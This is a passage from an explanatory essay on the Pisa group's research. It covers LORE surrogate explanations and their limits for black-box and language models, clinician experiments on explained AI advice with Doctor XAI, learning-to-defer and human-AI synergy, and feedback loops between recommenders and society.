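The 2022 version of LORE can also explain images by dividing them into patches. In one test, it found that a classifier would read a handwritten 9 as a 4 if a certain patch were white.

### Should anyone explain a black box afterwards?

A surrogate can match a black box's decisions without reproducing the reasons for them. For example, a bank's model might look up information about an applicant's neighbourhood that the applicant never supplied. LORE cannot use a feature missing from its data, so its tree would have to explain the decision with other features. Pedreschi and colleagues recognised hidden features as a very challenging problem and suggested adding public data to the explanation. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020), which presents another way to build a global model from local explanations, also warns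 that surrogates "may not entirely replicate the reasoning" of the black box.

One reply is to test explanations where the right answer is known. In the 2022 paper, Guidotti and colleagues did this with synthetic ground truth, comparing the features in an explanation with those that mattered. Such tests can expose a bad method, but they cannot confirm a particular explanation of a real bank's model, because the right answer there is unknown.

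Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went further in 2019, arguing that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other explanation is wrong for some people. For high-stakes decisions, she wanted models that are transparent from the start, which in her experience are often just as accurate on well-structured data.

Guidotti and colleagues replied in 2022 that this research was very promising but "still in its infancy", while opaque systems were already in use. *GLEAMS* (2024) describes a method that divides the input space into cells and fits a simple linear model in each. It too starts from the premise that it is hard to match the accuracy of black boxes with interpretable models.

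In the GLocalX paper, an ordinary decision tree was right about 90% of the time on the German credit data and the random forest only 75%, though the test set had just 89 people. On COMPAS, the tree scored 59%, the forest 55% and a neural network 61%. The forest was about five points ahead of the tree on Adult and Diva. The trees were hardly readable, with between 68 and 5,452 rules. Still, the black boxes had little advantage on credit and reoffending, which are two of the Pisa group's favourite examples. For an institution choosing a model in these fields, Rudin has the better argument.

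Regulators, courts and rejected applicants don't get to choose the model, so post-hoc explanation may be their only option. But LORE needs to query the model thousands of times, which an applicant can rarely do. Pedreschi and colleagues suggested "watchdog platforms" where people could pool the decisions they had received. These would provide data but wouldn't let people test new cases.

### What carries over to large language models?

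LORE needs a fixed list of features and a fixed set of decisions, but a language model takes text of any length, writes open-ended answers and may answer the same text differently the next time. LORE therefore fits only narrow uses of language models, such as sorting complaints into "urgent" and "not urgent".

For text, the 2022 version of LORE treats each word as present or absent and generates neighbouring texts by deleting words. In one example, it explained why a neural network had classified a message as about atheism, and which words would have to be missing for the label to change to Christianity. Guidotti and colleagues conceded that the shortened texts may be unrealistic. Rules based on the presence or absence of words also ignore word order, so they cannot distinguish "the bank sued the client" from "the client sued the bank".

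In 2018 Pedreschi and colleagues proposed first turning text into concepts with a tool such as TagMe, which links words to Wikipedia entries. They expected the objection that this explains one black box with another, and replied that this is acceptable if people already understand or trust the tool. A language model could do the conversion today, but it would hardly meet that condition.

The number of queries is another obstacle. With the settings in the 2022 paper (five neighbourhoods, two runs for each, 500 cases and 20 generations), one explanation takes around 100,000. That is easy with a small random forest but requires a lot of computation with a large language model.

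The local-first idea has held up better than the rules. According to *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025), local explanations are the most common kind for deep neural networks, global ones remain difficult in practice, and researchers are still trying to connect the two. Counterfactual questions also work for models that take prompts. A tester can change the applicant's age or contract in a prompt, ask again several times and see whether the answers change. This requires no surrogate, so fidelity is not an issue, but it reveals only the effects of changes the tester thinks to try.

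## What did the Pisa group find about people who work and live with AI?

Fidelity scores don't measure what people do after reading an explanation. Panigutti, Beretta, Giannotti and Pedreschi (2022) tested this with healthcare workers in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*. CORDIS lists the study under the ERC grant. The paper acknowledges only that grant, not HumanE-AI-Net or TAILOR.

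### Advice with and without an explanation

The researchers recruited 31 people through Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in studies for a small payment. They kept the results of 28: 20 nurses, five doctors and three people in other healthcare jobs.

Each participant read a patient's medical history and estimated, from 0 to 100%, the chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack. The participant then saw an AI system's prediction and gave a second estimate. Everyone did this for two patients, once with the prediction alone and once with an explanation as well, in random order.

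Doctor AI, a neural network that forecasts diagnoses from earlier ones, made the predictions. Doctor XAI, which works much like LORE, explained them. The screen showed each past diagnosis as a dot, blue if it had influenced the prediction and grey if it had not. Yellow dots marked diagnoses the patient had never had but which would have changed the prediction. A short text summarised the reasons.

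The main measure was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |F − I| / |A − I|

Here I is the participant's initial estimate, F is the final estimate and A is the AI's advice. Doctor AI answers only yes or no, and the researchers chose patients for whom it had correctly predicted a heart attack, so A was always 100. A nurse who raised an estimate from 40% to 58% would have moved 18 of a possible 60 points, which is a weight of 0.3.

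The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one, so at least half the participants ignored the unexplained advice. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002).

In the questionnaires, however, the explanation made no significant difference to how confident participants felt, how much they said they trusted the system or whether they wanted to use it. About half had asked for an explanation when they didn't get one, but many disliked the one they got. A doctor who had expected the explanation to make the decision easier found that the decision became "more of a lengthy and arduous process". Others worried about being replaced, even though the system only gave advice.

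The explanation changed people's estimates without improving their opinion of the system. Panigutti and colleagues interpreted the change as implicit trust, but also saw a possible link to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Their experiment cannot distinguish the two because the advice was always right. A nurse who had good reasons to move towards the correct advice would get the same score as one who would have followed any advice that came with an explanation. A third condition, with an irrelevant explanation, would have helped to separate trust from automation bias.

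The formula's use of absolute values is also a weakness, since a nurse who reacted to the advice by going down from 40% to 22% would get the same score of 0.3.

### A second round and a new interface

*Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, December 2023) reported the same experiment with 41 participants, 11 of them doctors. The median weight of advice was 0.33 with an explanation and 0.12 without (p = 0.003). Again, the questionnaires showed no significant difference in confidence, trust or intention to use the system.

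The two papers quote some of the same participants, so the 41 most likely include the original 28, and the larger study is probably not an independent replication. The gap between the medians shrank from 0.31 to 0.21 in the larger group.

The follow-up is more closely connected to the networks. Its acknowledgement lists the ERC grant as the main funding source and HumanE-AI-Net as one of several others. Giannotti is again a co-author.

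Its main addition is a new interface. Doctor XAI's raw output counts a diagnosis as 0.5 if the patient had it at the last visit, 0.25 if at the visit before, and so on. One rule required a value above 0.375 for a form of heart disease, and the patient's value was 0.75. The first interface already turned this into a sentence saying that the disease "was diagnosed at least once in the last two visits". That is much easier to read but less exact, since 0.75 means the patient had the diagnosis at both visits.

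Participants still complained about the medical codes and the amount of information on the screen. They also wanted to know how likely the heart attack was and how often the system was right. The new version reveals information in steps:

1. A list of patients, with those at high risk highlighted.
2. Basic facts about one patient.
3. An explanation in plain language, if the doctor asks for it.
4. The diagnoses that influenced the prediction.
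5. The full medical history, with codes that appear only when the doctor points at a dot.

The new version doesn't show how uncertain a prediction is, because Doctor AI did not provide that information. This was arguably the most important request, since a doctor needs to know when to doubt the advice.

The process was "co-design" only in a loose sense. Clinicians commented on the first version in a survey, and the researchers then redesigned it. Ten team members compared the two versions using a standard usability checklist and preferred the new one. None of them had a medical background, and one found the terminology too technical. It is still unknown whether the new interface helps doctors make better decisions.

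### Who should decide?

In both experiments the clinician made the final decision on every case. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the simplest form of hybrid decision-making, in which a person and a model share a decision. The survey, which Giannotti and Pedreschi co-wrote with three others, sorts the research into three approaches. It has no funding note between its conclusions and its references, where most papers put one, so crediting it to either network would be a guess.

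In the first approach, human oversight, the model makes a prediction and a person accepts or rejects it. For example, a moderator on a social network might check every message that a model has flagged as hate speech. This keeps a person in charge, but people are often poor overseers. Some reject good advice after seeing the model make one mistake, and others approve nearly everything. In a pilot study that Punzi and colleagues cite, a faulty system's recommendations influenced legal experts' decisions even when those recommendations were based on irrelevant or random factors.

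Checking everything also takes too much time. In the second approach, the model therefore decides some cases alone and leaves the rest to a person. The basic version, learning to reject, has the model abstain when it is likely to be wrong. The trouble is that the person may find the same cases just as hard. Learning to defer also takes the person's abilities into account:

decision(x) = h(x) if ρ(x) = 1, otherwise f(x)

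For a case x, h is the person's decision, f is the model's, and ρ is the deferral policy, which is 1 if the case should go to the person. Training chooses the model and the policy that together minimize the total loss from the model's mistakes on the cases it handles and the person's mistakes on the others. The loss can include the person's time.

One simple method estimates how likely the model and the moderator each are to be wrong, and gives the case to whichever is less likely to be. If the model has a 30% chance of misjudging a sarcastic message and the moderator has a 10% chance, the message goes to the moderator. If the message is in a dialect the moderator barely knows, and their chance of error rises to 40%, the model keeps it, even though 30% is still a high risk.

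To learn such a policy, the model needs correct answers and examples of human decisions, ideally made by the person who will later work with it. Collecting these examples is expensive, and the policy can become outdated as that person gains experience or leaves. Researchers have tried to use fewer examples by training another model to imitate the person. The ERC project's list on CORDIS includes a 2024 paper by Giannotti and five colleagues on a different problem, how to ensure that models that abstain are fair and interpretable.

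The third approach, learning together, comes closest to the goal of the HumanE AI plan, a system that learns from a user's objection and the reason for it. The model explains its answer, the person corrects the explanation, and the model uses the correction. In one example from the survey, a system answers that a magnet can pick up a penny. The user points out that not all metals are magnetic and that copper isn't. The system stores this and gets the question right the next time, without retraining. Other systems do retrain, for instance after a moderator marks a word as irrelevant to whether a message is hateful.

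Here, unlike in the clinical study, a person has to be able to edit explanations as well as read them. Punzi and colleagues found that researchers had made little effort to check whether models comply with corrections. The systems also had no good defence against wrong or malicious corrections.

The survey justifies this sharing on the grounds that people have better reasoning, common sense and grasp of context, while machines have speed and scale. Models have improved a great deal at all three human strengths since early 2024, so the case for sharing now depends more on whether people and models make different mistakes.

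### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), a study from outside the Pisa group, also focuses on how people and AI make different mistakes. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi define synergy as a team being more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone, which they describe as notoriously hard to achieve. A doctor who improves with AI advice may still be less accurate than the AI alone.

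In an invented example, a doctor and an AI system each judge 100 cases, and the doctor then makes the final decisions after seeing the AI's answers.

| First judgements | Cases | Final decision correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 65 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 12 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 84 |

The doctor alone was right in 75 cases and the AI alone in 85. The team was right in 84, so the advice helped the doctor a lot, but the hospital would have done slightly better with the AI alone. The doctor corrected seven of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overruled it eight times. If the doctor had accepted two more of the AI's correct answers, the team would have reached 86 and achieved synergy.

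If the final decision always keeps an answer that the doctor and the AI agree on, only their disagreements can make the joint decisions more or less accurate than either one's alone. The joint decisions are more accurate than the AI's if the doctor overrules it rightly more often than wrongly. They are more accurate than the doctor's if the AI's advice corrects more mistakes than it causes. Always trusting whichever is more accurate overall can't outperform both, because it only matches the accuracy of the better one.

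Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven clinical case studies and found what they call a "dominance trap". When the AI was much better than the clinicians, the clinicians could become less likely to correct it, and the synergy disappeared. The trap should become more common as models improve. Synergy could still occur despite automation bias if the people and the AI tended to make mistakes on different cases.

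Doctor AI was right about every patient in the Pisa experiments, so participants had no AI mistakes to correct. The experiments therefore measured whether an explanation helps people accept good advice, but not whether it helps them reject bad advice, which also matters.

Panigutti and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations failed to protect people from flawed algorithms, and others in which explanations increased over-reliance on clinical systems. One remedy they mention is to design systems that make users think for themselves first. Their own experiment did something similar by having participants commit to an estimate before seeing the advice. The explanation still swayed them. This was fine when the advice was correct, but it would be worrying if the advice were wrong.

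Weight of advice is therefore the wrong measure for a hospital to optimize. A better test would mix correct and incorrect AI predictions, compare final decisions with and without explanations, and count how often the AI's advice corrected clinicians' errors and how often clinicians corrected the AI's.

### When millions of people take the same advice

In KDD Lab's *Fosca Giannotti interview @ Workshops to design a Human Centered AI roadmap*, made for the HumanE AI project, Giannotti says that online technology is "creating bubbles" by steering people towards others who are too similar to them and towards things close to what they already buy. She warns that algorithms learn prejudices from the data people leave behind. She describes her ideal as AI that always explains its suggestions in language suited to the user.

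Explanations may help with prejudice, since they can expose a bad reason for a decision. They are less useful against bubbles, because a person can learn that a video appeared because of an earlier choice and still be in the bubble.

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) deals with this second problem. Giannotti is one of its 17 authors, along with HumanE-AI-Net's coordinator, Paul Lukowicz, and John Shawe-Taylor of University College London. The acknowledgements include HumanE-AI-Net and the ERC grant but not TAILOR. Of the group's work on people and AI, this paper has the clearest connection to HumanE-AI-Net, through both its funding and its authors.

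The argument is about recommenders, the systems that suggest posts, products or routes. Companies train recommenders on data about people's choices, and the recommendations influence the next choices, which become new data. Librarians and advertisers have always influenced people's choices, but recommenders are on nearly every platform, adapt to each user and can be retrained very quickly on the results.

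This feedback can have unintended effects. A shop's recommender may lead each customer to buy a greater variety of products while making customers' purchases more alike, because everyone discovers the same things. In a simulation of predictive policing, officers went to the districts with the most predicted crime and found more crime there because they were present, so the system sent them back. Eventually the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembled the historical data.

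The evidence on bubbles is more mixed than Giannotti's interview suggests. She co-wrote a 2019 paper with Pedreschi and two others in which algorithmic bias increased the fragmentation and polarisation of opinions, but this result came from a mathematical model. A study of YouTube that Pedreschi and colleagues cite found that recommendations can contribute to political polarisation, though mainly through users' existing preferences.

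The evidence is clearer for the traffic jams that the HumanE AI plan had warned about. Cornacchia and colleagues used a traffic simulator and found that navigation services may increase travel time and carbon dioxide emissions once the share of drivers who use them passes a threshold. Something similar happened in 2017 in Leonia, New Jersey, where navigation apps sent drivers from congested highways through the small town's narrow streets, and residents could not get out of their driveways.

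Pedreschi and colleagues conclude that the remedy must include law and politics as well as better technology. A few large companies own what Pedreschi's team calls the "means of recommendation" and design recommenders for profit and to benefit individual users. The researchers call for political intervention to spread this ownership among many smaller companies and society more broadly.

The traffic example supports the first part of this argument better than the second. Drivers have little reason to take a slower route for the good of the town, so somebody has to set rules. But ten small navigation companies, each looking for the fastest route, could flood the same streets as one large company, and they would find it harder to coordinate. In the policing example, a technical correction helped. The researchers made the system less likely to send officers back to a district as it recorded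 the crimes they discovered there. A law may still be necessary to make an owner adopt such a correction, but that supports regulation rather than breaking up companies.

The idea of coevolution had already appeared two years earlier in the title of Giannotti's 2021 article with Dirk Helbing and others, which CORDIS lists as *Ethics of smart cities: Towards value-sensitive design and co-evolving city life*. Value-sensitive design means considering values such as privacy and fairness while building a technology, instead of trying to repair the harm later. A navigation service designed this way might consider a town's residents as well as the drivers when choosing routes.

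The main obstacle to testing any of this is a lack of data. Pedreschi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that examine the whole feedback loop, and most of the available data show what users chose but not what the platform had recommended just before. To follow the loop, researchers would need the recommendations, the users' reactions and the dates on which the company retrained the system, over a long period. Companies have this information but rarely share it. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, may give approved researchers access, though in 2023 it was unclear how. Pedreschi and colleagues also propose letting outside researchers run experiments on the platforms, for example by changing a recommender's settings for one group of users and comparing that group with another.
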